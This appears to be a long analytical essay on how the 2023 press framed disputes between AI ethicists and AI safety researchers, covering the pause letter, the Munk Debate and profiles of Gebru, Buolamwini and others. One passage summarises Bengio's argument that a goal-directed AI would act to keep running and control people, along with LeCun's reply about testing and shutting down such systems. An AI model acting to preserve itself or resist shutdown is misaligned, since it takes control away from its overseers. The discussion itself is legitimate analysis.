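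Vice went furthest in describing motives. It called longtermism "a kind of secular religion" of the Silicon Valley elite and named Sam Bankman-Fried as an adherent. It quoted Arvind Narayanan calling the letter's questions about replacing humanity "nonsense", and only later reported his view that they are "valid long-term concerns" that people use to divert attention from present harms.

Vice also missed a point of agreement. It quoted Bender saying that the real risks include the concentration of power in people's hands. It also reported that Yoshua Bengio, a signer, saw a dangerous concentration of power in AI, and that Tegmark feared losing control to unelected people in tech companies. Vice dismissed these comments as having "hints of fear-mongering" and said they offered no concrete measure beyond the pause. But it had already quoted the letter's call for independent audits, and Bengio's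 explanation that governments needed the six months to learn how to audit these systems. A reporter who compared the quotes could have written that all three feared the power of a few companies but disagreed about whether a pause would help.

These four articles show how a report can keep or lose the substance of a dispute. Because they are not a representative sample of the coverage, they don't show how often reporters lost that substance.

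### The Munk Debate

The format of the Munk Debate on 22 June 2023 framed AI risk as a conflict before any reporter covered it. The organizers set a motion, "AI research and development poses an existential threat", put two people on each side and had the audience vote before and after. According to a forum post, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion at the start. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing against the motion and declares the skeptics the winners.

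The skeptics won, but about 64% of the audience still thought AI posed an existential threat, so the vote could support opposite headlines. The Canadian news site The Hub chose the 64% figure for its headline, which Munk Debates (2023) reposted with a summary that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. That misreads the vote, because three points is the net change. If 10% of the audience had moved toward the skeptics and 7% had moved away, the net change would also have been three points, although 17% had changed their minds.

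Neither headline conveys any of the arguments. The Hub did publish them elsewhere, in separate interviews that its executive director, Rudyard Griffiths, recorded with all four debaters before the event. (Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, is not the Margaret Mitchell who answered the pause letter.)

| Debater | Main argument | View of malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, for | AI smarter than people may come soon, and people could misuse it or lose control of it | Almost certain once such AI is widely available |
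| Max Tegmark, for | People could lose control to a rogue AI, or gradually, as firms and armies that hand decisions to AI outcompete the rest | A separate route to extinction |
| Yann LeCun, against | Safe AI is an engineering problem, like a safe jet engine, and people will not build it if they can't make it safe | A real danger, but defenders are more numerous and will have better AI |
| Melanie Mitchell, against | AI systems have no desires or agency of their own, and society is resilient | The only plausible extinction scenario, but still not one she believes |

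The two skeptics even disagreed about superhuman AI. LeCun thought engineers would eventually build it and make it subservient, while Melanie Mitchell doubted that AI would become autonomous enough to replace people in the near future. Another forum post, *Munk Debate on AI*, pointed out the mismatch and expressed the wish that LeCun had been paired with someone who shared his view that superhuman AI can easily be made safe.

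LeCun also told Griffiths that systems like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe", and that scaling them up would not fix this even if it produced human-level intelligence, which he did not expect. This was his reason for wanting to replace them with a more controllable design, though in a two-sided story it looks like an accidental concession.

All four debaters took malicious use seriously but disagreed about whether society's defenses would hold. Griffiths helped bring this out by asking which opposing argument they found most credible, rather than what they thought of their opponents, as a reporter who wanted a feud would.

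### The "godfathers" fall out

Journalists call Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun the "godfathers of AI" because the three shared the 2018 Turing Award. The nickname suits a story about a feud because it makes three computer scientists recognizable and makes them sound like family, so their disagreement looks like a rift.

The "godfathers" label also encourages reporters to count how many of the three hold a view. Fortune (2023) wrote in July that business leaders and technologists, including two of the three godfathers, saw AI as a potential source of humanity's downfall. Readers may take two out of three as a measure of expert opinion, although a prize committee chose these three for their inventions, not for their knowledge of AI's effects on society, and none of them is an AI ethicist.

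On Facebook in October, LeCun asked experts who did not believe in extinction threats to speak up, and Bengio argued with him in public. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*, a short item in a Canadian newsletter, put Hinton on "Team AI Might Kill Us All". Though brief, it explained much of the substance: Bengio feared bad actors and an AI that acts to preserve itself, while LeCun wanted facts instead of hypotheticals and trusted open-source collaboration to keep AI under control. It presented the exchange as an intelligent debate rather than a broken friendship.

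*The Peak* left out the reasons behind each view, though both men had given them to *The Hub* in June. Bengio argued that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay in operation, since it must do so to achieve the goal, and therefore to control its surroundings, including people. LeCun replied to this kind of worry that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and that engineers can leave it out of machines. He said baboons have the urge because they live in hierarchies, while orangutans don't live that way and lack it. But Bengio's argument doesn't depend on such an urge, because the AI would seek control only as a means to something else. LeCun's better answer was that engineers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, test them in isolation and turn off any that misbehaved. Without these arguments, readers of *The Peak* could only choose which "godfather" of AI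 to believe, rather than ask whether such testing would catch an AI that sought control.

LeCun disagreed publicly with Hinton and Bengio, but he described both as friends. He called Hinton "an old friend" who had begun to worry after deciding that human-level AI was perhaps 20 years away instead of 50 or 100. He said they disagreed over whether an intelligent system would necessarily want to dominate. Bengio, he said, worried more about immediate threats than about a machine taking over the world.

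### Hostility outside the press

There is better evidence of a feud between AI ethicists and AI safety researchers. In November 2022, a couple of weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Scott Aaronson said in a talk at the University of Texas at Austin that the two communities "despise each other". He compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, the nearly identical rebel groups in a Monty Python film. The 2023 coverage can't have caused hostility he had already described.

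Aaronson, however, was a newcomer who had just begun a year at OpenAI working on AI safety. He admitted in the talk that months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing. Häggström, who quotes the remark, finds it "overly pointed" but truer than one might wish.

Häggström also disputes that the feud is symmetrical. In his experience, AI safety researchers almost never express annoyance at AI ethicists' work, though he names the occasional snide remark from Eliezer Yudkowsky as one exception. They are frustrated by the ethicists' insistence that talk of extinction is harmful and ought to stop. This is an informal impression from someone closer to the safety side, but it agrees with the documents of the pause letter dispute, in which the ethicists called the letter's philosophy dangerous and the institute answered by thanking people who work on present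 harms.

AI safety advocates were harsher toward people who denied the risk altogether. Tegmark complained to The Hub of "snarky dismissal" and compared the deniers to characters in *Don't Look Up*, a film in which people ignore an approaching comet. Melanie Mitchell told Griffiths that it is "great marketing" for a company to say its AI could destroy humanity. The insults and theories about motives came mostly from the participants, not from reporters.

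### How separate the two fields are

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four ways two research fields can deal with each other: try to discredit the other side, refuse to engage with it, share conferences with it while talking past it, or work on common problems while admitting where they disagree. News coverage favors the first, because two groups that ignore each other produce no event to report. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think confrontation can be useful because it can expose assumptions about whose evidence counts, but they blame hasty blog posts and shallow exchanges on social media for turning it toxic.

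To see what the fields have in common, they compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, collected up to July 2025. The ethics papers came from the two main conferences on the subject. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and gathered 1,397 more from 35 research organizations and some individual researchers. One of them read the abstracts and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk. In one round the coder could use categories from either field, so an ethics paper on hacked chatbots could receive a safety label.

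Ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination, and safety papers with badly specified systems. Methods that involve affected people in a system's design were common in ethics papers but almost absent from safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including AI systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The two fields can still have different purposes when they study the same risk. Ethicists want explanations of an AI system's behavior so that someone can be held accountable after it fails, while safety researchers want them in order to prevent the failure.

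The language of the two sets of papers also grew more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn, though, that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound the same. The evidence for the overlap in topics is also limited, because a single coder identified it and nobody can tell how often a second coder would have agreed. The study did not measure hostility, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that funding and community life may be driving the confrontation.

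Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied people instead of topics in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on ethics or safety, by 20,690 authors. They called a paper or author "pure" if only one field's keywords appeared, and "mixed" if both did. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field.

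The share was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers, both lower than the total. This is possible because a collaboration across the fields lowers the share for both fields but is counted only once in the total. For example, 882 collaborations within safety, 682 within ethics and 318 between them would produce all three percentages. This example includes no mixed authors, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left them out of this calculation or assigned each to a field.

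That matters because 51% of the 4,564 people with at least two papers were mixed, while 27% were pure safety and 22% pure ethics. The 51% probably overstates how many researchers belonged to both fields, since a safety researcher could count as mixed after one paper that used an ethics keyword. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. Still, dividing the field into two groups leaves out about half of its regular authors.

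Some of the other gaps are small. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller present as a sign of fragility. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of the dependence comes from research networks concentrating around a few prolific people. Similarly, 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels. The fields are measurably separate, but these two comparisons don't support a word as strong as Roytburg and Miller's "schism".

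### What the feud story got right and what it hid

The conflict frame accurately described the dispute over the pause letter, which well-known AI ethicists deliberately attacked in public and in strong words. It described the two fields as a whole much less accurately, because their researchers mostly worked separately rather than in conflict.

The frame also hid how well some of the two sides' demands fit together. The pause letter called for audits by outside experts, while Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to document and disclose their training data and the design of their models, which is information auditors would need. A reporter could have asked both sides whether they would support a single law requiring audits and disclosure.

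The feud story also hid some of the real disagreement. Both documents say that unelected tech leaders should not decide the future of AI. Gebru and colleagues added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not decide it either, and they wanted migrants, gig workers, artists and the people who filter disturbing AI output to have a say. Bengio wanted governments to have time to check the systems. None of the four articles about the dispute compared the two sides' answers to the serious political question of who gets to decide.

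Dori-Hacohen fitted the story of two sides worst. Reporters quoted her among the letter's critics, but Fox Business noted that she agreed with some of the letter's points and objected to its use of her research. The paper, "Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor", argued that AI already in use could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change, so in her work the present harms and the threat to humanity were the same subject.

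## Profiles of women and minority researchers as early warners

News reports on the pause letter usually gave AI ethicists a few sentences each for their criticism. Magazine profiles and long interviews gave them far more room. Many of these pieces told an early-warner story, in which a researcher sees the dangers of AI before most people do and those in power ignore or punish her. The main subjects in 2023 were women, many of them women of color.

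The early-warner story depends on three claims that readers can check: the researcher gave a warning, events proved it right, and people who could have acted did not. All three claims have to be about the same danger.

### Rolling Stone's five early warners

Lorena O'Neil's "These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI" appeared in Rolling Stone in August 2023 and was republished by Rolling Stone India. O'Neil opened with Timnit Gebru at AI conferences, where she would see four or five Black people among five to seven thousand attendees. Gebru considered who built AI systems and what they used them for, and concluded that "we have a problem". The article therefore presented the problem first as one of representation, before discussing any research.

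O'Neil went on to four other researchers. Each of the five accounts pairs a warning with some evidence, but the warnings are about quite different things:

| Researcher | Warning and evidence in the article | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Language models repeat prejudices in their training text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued "the woman worked as" with "a prostitute". | Lost her job at Google in 2020 and founded the DAIR Institute |
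| Joy Buolamwini | Face-analysis software makes the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%. | Founded the Algorithmic Justice League and spoke to President Biden at a private meeting on AI |
| Safiya Noble | Search engines reinforce racism. A search for "Black girls" returned racist pornography. | Published *Algorithms of Oppression* in 2018 and later founded a research center |
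| Rumman Chowdhury | Social media algorithms have hidden biases. Twitter's image cropping favored white women's faces over those of people of color. | Elon Musk bought Twitter and eliminated her team; she founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence |
| Seeta Peña Gangadharan | Automated systems can shut poor people out of services. A Los Angeles housing system repeatedly found an older Black woman ineligible. | Continued to study surveillance, including at Amazon warehouses |

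Only Gebru and Chowdhury fit the pattern of a researcher whose employer got rid of her or her team. Gangadharan had co-founded a nonprofit and was a professor at the London School of Economics. O'Neil reported no retaliation against Gangadharan.

The article covers more research than a reader would expect from its headline. O'Neil explained why filtering offensive words out of training data can backfire. A filter that removes "twink" also removes text in which gay people use the word playfully, so the model learns less about how they talk about themselves. She also reported a large Twitter experiment in which the algorithm boosted the political right more than the left. In Canada, it boosted the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. But her dates for the experiment conflict. She wrote that Chowdhury joined Twitter in the spring after Gebru's dismissal, which would be 2021, and then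 ran an experiment that lasted from April to August 2020.

The best-known numbers come from "Gender Shades", a 2018 paper in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, whom O'Neil called "white men". One cause was that the companies had trained their systems on too few dark faces. Buolamwini took up the subject after a face detector failed to detect her face until she put on a white Halloween mask.

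O'Neil moved from "Gender Shades" to wrongful arrests in Detroit, including that of Porcha Woodruff, whom police held for 11 hours when she was eight months pregnant. Police use a different kind of software, which matches a face against photographs of known people. If one system often mistakes women for men, that is a good reason to test related systems, but its error rate doesn't measure how often police software picks the wrong person. The arrests are evidence of harm independent of the study.

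### The firing as a turning point

O'Neil mentioned Gebru's departure from Google early in the article and described it in detail halfway through. Gebru and her colleagues had submitted "Stochastic Parrots", which had passed Google's usual review. Managers then told the Google employees among them to take their names off the paper. Gebru offered to do so if Google told her who had criticized it and made its reviews more transparent, and said she would otherwise consider resigning. She also emailed a group of women at Google Brain, one of the company's AI teams, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and advising them to stop writing their documents. The next day she learned she no longer had a job.

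O'Neil included Google's response. The company maintained that Gebru had resigned. Its head of AI, Jeff Dean, said that the paper raised valid concerns but ignored too much relevant research, and in 2021 he apologized for the way Google had handled her exit.

Shorter accounts of Gebru's ouster from Google lost much of the detail. Pringle (2023), in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*, wrote in Fortune that a paper warning of bias had "triggered" the decision. In a tribute to Gebru for Time's 2022 list of influential people, Noble went further and wrote that the paper had exposed discrimination and environmental harm in AI systems "at the company". The paper, "Stochastic Parrots", reviewed existing criticism of language models in general, so it could not have exposed anything secret about Google's. Noble was also a friend of Gebru's and an adviser to her institute.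 Tributes can be partial, but readers who know only this version will picture a whistleblower with inside information.

In O'Neil's article, the firing also serves as a test of character. Noble saw Gebru's midnight tweet and wrote to ask if she was all right. Chowdhury spoke out against Google's treatment of her. Geoffrey Hinton, who also worked at Google, said nothing in public. He told the magazine that he had never interacted with Gebru there and that colleagues he trusted had conflicting views. His silence may lower a reader's opinion of him as a colleague, but it isn't evidence about whether AI could escape human control.

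O'Neil drew the contrast between the two groups most sharply when she wrote of language models that "the men who created them have cried crisis". That description fits Hinton and Sam Altman fairly well, but not all the signers of the extinction statement, whom O'Neil grouped together as "AI Doomers". The women who signed it included Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic; and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer of Google DeepMind.

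### A question about a different risk

O'Neil introduced Hinton and the other signers, quoted the extinction statement in full, and asked in the next sentence, "How would that risk have changed if we'd listened to Gebru?"

"That risk" can only mean the risk of extinction from AI, and Gebru had not warned of it. Her paper covered prejudice in training data, the environmental impact of large models and the difficulty of knowing what such large text collections contain. In May she had told the Guardian, in remarks Pringle reported, that talk of machines that think for themselves "takes the attention away from real harms" and lets companies blame the tool for what they have built.

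For example, suppose Ana Reyes had warned the council in the invented city of Harwick that its housing program would reject eligible families. Years later, the audit proves her right, and a journalist can fairly write that the council should have listened. But the journalist first quotes Paul Lind's warning that future systems could escape human control, and then asks how that risk would have changed if the council had listened to Reyes. Testing the program would have spared 200 applicants a wrongful rejection, but it would not have shown anyone how to control a future system.

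One argument could connect Gebru's warning to extinction. "Stochastic Parrots" asked in its subtitle whether language models can be too big. If companies had answered yes and built smaller models with carefully documented data, the very powerful systems that frighten Hinton might now be further away. A reporter could have put that argument to both Gebru and Hinton. O'Neil instead followed her question with examples of biased systems and of content moderators in Kenya, some of whom earned as little as $1.32 an hour, and concluded that the problems "aren't hypothetical". Those harms are serious, but they don't connect Gebru's warning to extinction.

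Later O'Neil used "existential" in a second sense. Hinton had said that Gebru's concerns were less existentially serious than a takeover by machines, and she responded by writing of worsening racism and sexism, "That is an existential concern." AI safety researchers use the word for threats to all of humanity, whereas O'Neil seems to have meant a grave threat to the lives of particular people. Either use is defensible, but switching between them makes it look as though Hinton had denied that discrimination harms anyone, when he had told the magazine that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

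Gebru had objected to people confusing the warnings. In July she appeared with Noble and Ifeoma Ozoma, a former Pinterest policy manager, in Bloomberg's *Whistleblowers Warn About the Dark Side of AI* (2023). She said many people had taken the pause letter for what she had been asking for all along, and that she and her co-authors had to publish a reply to show they were "different from those people". A few weeks later, an article presenting her as the person who could have reduced the risk of extinction repeated the confusion in a more flattering form.

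The headline has the same ambiguity because "Warn Us About AI" does not specify the danger. A reader worried about extinction can therefore come away believing that Gebru foresaw that risk.

### Research and biography in other profiles

*You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), New York magazine's profile of the linguist Emily Bender, begins "Nobody likes an I-told-you-so" and then lists the chatbot troubles that followed Bender's work. But Weil also spends many paragraphs on the ideas, starting with a thought experiment that Bender published with Alexander Koller in 2020.

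Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies well enough to answer in B's place without A noticing. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to use some sticks for defense. The octopus can't help, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick and has only learned which words tend to follow which. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained on text alone learns the form of language but not its meaning.

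Weil also included a response from an opponent, Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford. He argued that a word's meaning lies in the contexts where it appears, so a system that has processed billions of words may have learned a good deal of meaning from them. Bender and Manning had debated this before an audience in 2022. They also disagreed about how children learn language. Bender thought they learn through relationships with their caregivers, while Manning thought they teach themselves, much as a language model does. Weil reported that Manning was a partner in a fund that invests in AI and that Bender had no financial stake.

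Readers have enough explanation to judge whether the warning came true, but the answer is less clear than the opening implies. Weil's list of troubles includes ChatGPT writing decent college essays. That fits the first half of the octopus story, where the imitation succeeds, but a decent essay doesn't prove that its writer understands nothing. Buolamwini's warning is much easier to check, since anyone with the software and enough photographs can count the errors.

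The profile also tells readers that Bender has cats named Euclid and Euler, wears octopus earrings and once tested her boyfriend's ear for intonation by greeting him with an insult. The more relevant biographical details are that she had turned down an Amazon recruiter and had tenure, which she said was there so that she could speak up. Nobody punished Bender for her early warnings, but the article presents her co-authors Gebru and Margaret Mitchell as having been punished with the loss of their jobs. Weil wrongly wrote that this happened after "Stochastic Parrots" came out in March 2021, though a few lines later she dated their departures to December 2020 and February 2021.

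The Guardian put biography first in its May interview with Gebru. The headline, *‘There was all sorts of toxic behaviour’* (Harris, 2023), refers to her experience at work, and the summary beneath it introduces an "Ethiopian-born computer scientist" who lost her job and "knows all too much about discrimination". Pringle's article for Fortune drew on the same interview but reported mostly her arguments. Gebru called the AI boom a gold rush, said that companies would not regulate themselves without outside pressure, and insisted that people decide whether to build these systems at all.

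Bloomberg's program, part of Emily Chang's interview series *The Circuit*, was mainly about speaking out. Chang asked the three women what had given them the courage, whether it was lonely and how their companies had reacted. Ozoma described persuading Pinterest to stop promoting former slave plantations as wedding venues. The company received more than fifty favorable articles for the decision, and her manager then gave her a poor performance review for being biased. The story had nothing to do with AI. Gebru referred to "Stochastic Parrots" as the paper she lost her job over, but the program didn't explain what it argued.

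Still, Ozoma and Gebru complicated the heroic version of the story. Ozoma said that "no one should make themselves a martyr" and that she would not have hired a lawyer while at Pinterest if she had had children who depended on her health insurance. Gebru recalled that she had avoided protests before she became a citizen. Their accounts suggest that whether a person can give a warning depends on money and legal status as well as courage, and that employees who stayed silent may have seen the same problems.

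Publicity for Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI*, published in October, used its contrast with extinction warnings as a selling point. According to the description in the Social Science Research Council's *Unmasking AI* entry, the book "goes beyond the headlines about existential risks produced by Big Tech". The host of WNYC Studios' *Bias in A.I. and the Risks of Continued Development* said Buolamwini wanted people to think less about the Terminator and more about present threats. KQED's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini on Preserving the Humanity in AI* repeated a description of her as the "conscience of the A-I revolution".

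Buolamwini's longer interview with The Markup, a nonprofit news site, fits the contrast less neatly, because one of the fears she described is not so far from the Terminator. When the site's chief executive asked what kept her up at night, she talked about unfair hiring, health care and housing decisions, but also about four-legged robots carrying guns. She feared that someone would add face recognition to them and that they would mistake civilians for fighters when deciding whom to shoot. She said these robots "haunt my sleep" (Syed, 2023, *'Unmasking AI' and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*).

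In Syed's interview, Buolamwini also described a Canadian company that trained a voice test for early Alzheimer's disease on native English speakers. The test wrongly classified some French speakers as having the disease. She argued that a system can work for the people its makers had in mind and fail for others, and that buyers should ask where the data came from. This anecdote takes about as much space as the one about the white mask and explains more about how bias gets into a system.

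Unlike the usual profile, Time's short entry on Gebru in its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI gave more space to her work than to her departure from Google, which it covered in a few lines with both sides' versions. One part of that work concerns badly paid workers who label data and filter content. The other concerns the beliefs of people who want to build artificial general intelligence, which Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace partly to eugenics. Readers would not learn of this second argument from a profile built around her departure.

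### Whether anyone overlooked them

"Overlooked" can mean that journalists ignored a researcher or that companies and governments ignored her advice. Gebru's case is the easiest to check, and on press attention the record is clear:

- In December 2020, two weeks after Gebru left Google, MIT Technology Review's *I started crying* (2020) opened with "By now, we've all heard some version of the story."
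- The same month, VentureBeat's *Timnit Gebru* interview described her as one of the best-known Black female AI researchers in the world.
- In the summer of 2021, WIRED (2021) ran a long feature on the affair.
- Also in 2021, Fortune's *Timnit Gebru* (2021) entry in its list of great leaders praised her for having "tirelessly sounded the alarm" and noted that thousands of AI professionals had protested her departure.
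- In 2022, Time named her among the world's 100 most influential people. By then, according to Verso Books' *Timnit Gebru* page, she had also appeared in the journal Nature's list of ten people who helped shape science.

Buolamwini was also already known. Strickland wrote in *Why AI should move slow and fix things* that her 2016 TED talk on biased algorithms had more than 1.6 million views and attracted attention years before she finished her doctorate. O'Neil's closing plea, "This time, let's listen", therefore came after journalists had spent years listening to at least two of her five subjects. The plea may be fairer in the case of Gangadharan, whose work on welfare and housing systems had no famous firing to attract reporters.

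The press arguably covered Gebru's departure more than her findings. In her 2020 interviews she talked a lot about working conditions and relatively little about language models, and she told Bloomberg that most people still did not know what a large language model was when she wrote about them. But the dispute also made the paper famous. Weil reported that it "went viral, at least by academic standards" and that its title entered the vocabulary of the technology industry. Altman tweeted a joke based on the title four days after the release of ChatGPT.

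In an interview with The Markup, Gebru said that journalists should be a check on power, and that no check remains when they add to Silicon Valley's power. She was criticizing a New York Times article about language models by Steven Johnson, who replied that taking these models seriously is "not just 'AI hype'". Reporters can cover a well-known researcher's subject the way companies prefer, so the number of profiles of Gebru doesn't show how often this happened.

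The evidence that anyone acted on the warnings is mixed and differs by technology, but there were real changes in face recognition. Buolamwini told Syed that all the American companies in her audits had since stepped back, to varying degrees, from selling face recognition to the police, and that more than half a dozen cities had restricted police use of it. She remembered people's eyes glazing over when she mentioned AI bias, but by 2023 national governments had put AI near the top of their agendas.

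In a 2022 interview with Fortune, Gebru counted the city bans as wins but said that harmful uses were increasing overall, in warfare and at the US-Mexico border. There were fewer wins on language models. Companies released them to the public quickly, and Google itself released a chatbot, Bard, in 2023.

Disbanded ethics teams are the best evidence that companies ignored their internal critics. Musk eliminated Chowdhury's team at Twitter, and Gebru told Bloomberg that Microsoft, Google and Twitch had laid off ethics staff too. She thought that companies "don't even need to pretend anymore". But technology companies cut many kinds of jobs in those months, so to show that they had singled out ethics staff, a reporter would need to compare ethics layoffs with other layoffs at the same companies. Losing a team that checks for harm matters either way, because there may be no one else to do it.

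In the same program, Noble said that ten years earlier it had been very hard to have such a conversation at all, and she took the change as a reason for hope. An account in which the warnings had late and partial influence is less dramatic than one in which nobody heard them, but it is closer to what happened.

### The list with no women

In early December 2023 The New York Times published "Who's Who Behind the Dawn of the Modern Artificial Intelligence Movement", a guide to twelve people, all of them men. VentureBeat's *Fei-Fei Li and the binders full of women in AI* lists them: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Bill Gates, Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton, Reid Hoffman, Elon Musk, Satya Nadella, Larry Page, Peter Thiel, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg.

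VentureBeat's writer was most bothered by the absence of Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created ImageNet. This collection of labeled photographs enabled the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition that started the deep learning boom. Li had published a memoir that fall and discussed it in interviews with several major outlets, so the Times almost certainly knew of her. The writer, a woman covering AI, was also tired of raising the subject and would rather have written about problems with OpenAI's board.

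The Conversation's *The AI industry is on the verge of becoming another boys' club* responded to the list by connecting it to a longer history of leaving women out of accounts of science. It also noted that, less than a week earlier, news had broken that a software conference had listed a fake, computer-generated woman as a speaker. Brookings' *Recognizing the unhidden figures in AI*, a later reply for Women's History Month, highlighted women working on AI research and policy.

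The omission is good evidence that a leading newspaper could tell the story of AI without women, but weaker evidence that the press ignored AI ethicists. The Times was listing people who had helped bring about the AI boom, and Li belongs on such a list because she advanced the technology. The newspaper also left out men, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the other two "godfathers of AI".

Yudkowsky's inclusion gives the critics a stronger argument. He is known mainly for his extinction warnings, so the Times was evidently willing to include people who influenced the debate by warning about AI. It is hard to see a principle that would include him and exclude Gebru.

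A list of twelve men is more surprising the larger the share of women among the people the editors could have chosen. If editors chose at random from a pool that was 10% women, a list of twelve would have no women about 28% of the time (0.9 to the twelfth power). The chance falls to about 7% if the pool is 20% women and about 0.2% if it is 41%. Editors do not choose at random, but these probabilities show that much of the result comes from defining the story as one about founders, chief executives and investors, who are mostly men.

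In September, TIME (2023) announced that 41 of its 100 most influential people in AI were women or nonbinary. They included Gebru, Bender, Buolamwini, Chowdhury and Margaret Mitchell, as well as artists, executives and an 18-year-old activist. Jacobs (2023) explained in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* that the magazine wanted people grappling with the ethics of AI as well as industry leaders. The Daily Tribune reproduced part of the list, in which Gebru and Chowdhury appear alongside Hinton, Bengio and Max Tegmark with no sign that they belonged to opposing camps.

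Time had also published Yudkowsky's essay in March and a May cover on whether AI could mean the end of humanity. Its readers could therefore find both kinds of warning, though in different issues and with very different prominence.

In February 2024, TechCrunch started a series of interviews with women in AI. *The women in AI making a difference* (2024), which introduced the series, called their time in the spotlight "well-deserved — and overdue". Early subjects included Irene Solaiman, the head of global policy at Hugging Face, the European politician Eva Maydell, and Krystal Kauffman, a research fellow at Gebru's institute. A series lets a publication present women with different jobs and opinions, whereas a profile of five early warners has to find a belief they share. But a separate series on women leaves the main account of AI's history unchanged, and the Times could have corrected its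 own account by choosing different people.

### The argument from privilege

In O'Neil's article, Chowdhury also said that "Doomer or existentialist people" tend to be of a particular race, gender and income. She argued that because they are wealthy, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, they think the world's biggest problem is whether AI could set off a nuclear weapon.

The descriptive part of the argument is that people who fear extinction are mostly well-off white men. O'Neil gave no figures for this, and her broad use of "Doomer" made this easier to claim, since a category that includes the heads of AI companies will contain many rich men. The description also leaves out signers of the extinction statement who don't match it, such as Song, Amodei, Ibrahim and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Time put Zeng, Amodei and Ibrahim on its list too, so they were hardly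 unknown to journalists. None of them fits a story in which women and people of color warn about present harms while white men worry about the future, and profiles of this type did not mention them.

Testing the causal claim that privilege produces the fear of extinction requires comparing people who have that fear with people in similar positions who don't. AI researchers are mostly men, and Gebru's count at conferences suggests that few were Black. If 80% of all AI researchers are men, and 80% of those who fear extinction are also men, then being a man doesn't explain the fear. LeCun and Marc Andreessen are also wealthy white men, but they dismissed the danger that Hinton and Tegmark warned about, so something other than race, sex and income must account for the difference.

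Public polls could also test this argument if they included a question specifically about extinction and broke down the answers by income, race and sex. If the argument is right, rich white men should be the most worried about extinction and poorer women of color the least. A general question about concern over AI would not work, because someone who answers "very concerned" may be thinking of losing a job or of police cameras. Even a clear pattern would need careful interpretation, because people who work with computers tend to earn more, so a difference by income could reflect familiarity with AI.

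A weaker version of Chowdhury's claim, that people notice the problems they run into, is much more plausible. Buolamwini began her research because face-detection software failed to detect her face, and a team whose members all had light skin might have sold the same software for years without noticing the problem. This is a strong reason to have many kinds of people test AI systems, as Chowdhury did that August when she helped run an event where thousands of members of the public tried to make chatbots misbehave. It is no reason to dismiss what other people have noticed. Someone could argue that Hinton fears extinction because he is comfortable, and someone else could equally argue that Gebru doesn't because she has more urgent troubles, but neither argument is evidence of how likely extinction is.

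The argument is also hard to reconcile with what other early warners said about themselves. "We have a lot of privilege sitting here," Ozoma said on Bloomberg's program, and Gebru, who had a doctorate from Stanford and had worked at Apple, Microsoft and Google, agreed that she could afford to lose a job when others could not. Buolamwini, a Black woman who has spent her career working on discrimination, also fears armed robots.

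Chowdhury's second criticism, which doesn't depend on anyone's race or sex, was of executives who say that they are building something terrible and that only they have the skill to prevent it. This best fits the heads of AI companies, who gain authority from both claims. It fits Bengio poorly, because he wanted governments to learn how to check the companies' systems. Readers can judge whether the criticism fits someone by looking at what that person proposes and who would be in charge.

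## How the press portrayed those warning of extinction

Unlike the profiles of early warners, articles about people who warned of extinction had no single storyline. Some portrayed an inventor who regretted his invention, others a believer in a strange subculture, and others a lobby with rich backers. Most combined facts readers could check, such as grants and job titles, with suggestions of religious fervor or greed, which were much harder to check.

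### The repentant inventor

On 1 May 2023, Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, and described his "journey from A.I. groundbreaker to doomsayer". Metz detailed the work that made Hinton a groundbreaker. In 2012, Hinton and two students built a neural network that taught itself to identify objects in photographs. Google paid $44 million for their company, and one of the students, Ilya Sutskever, became OpenAI's chief scientist.

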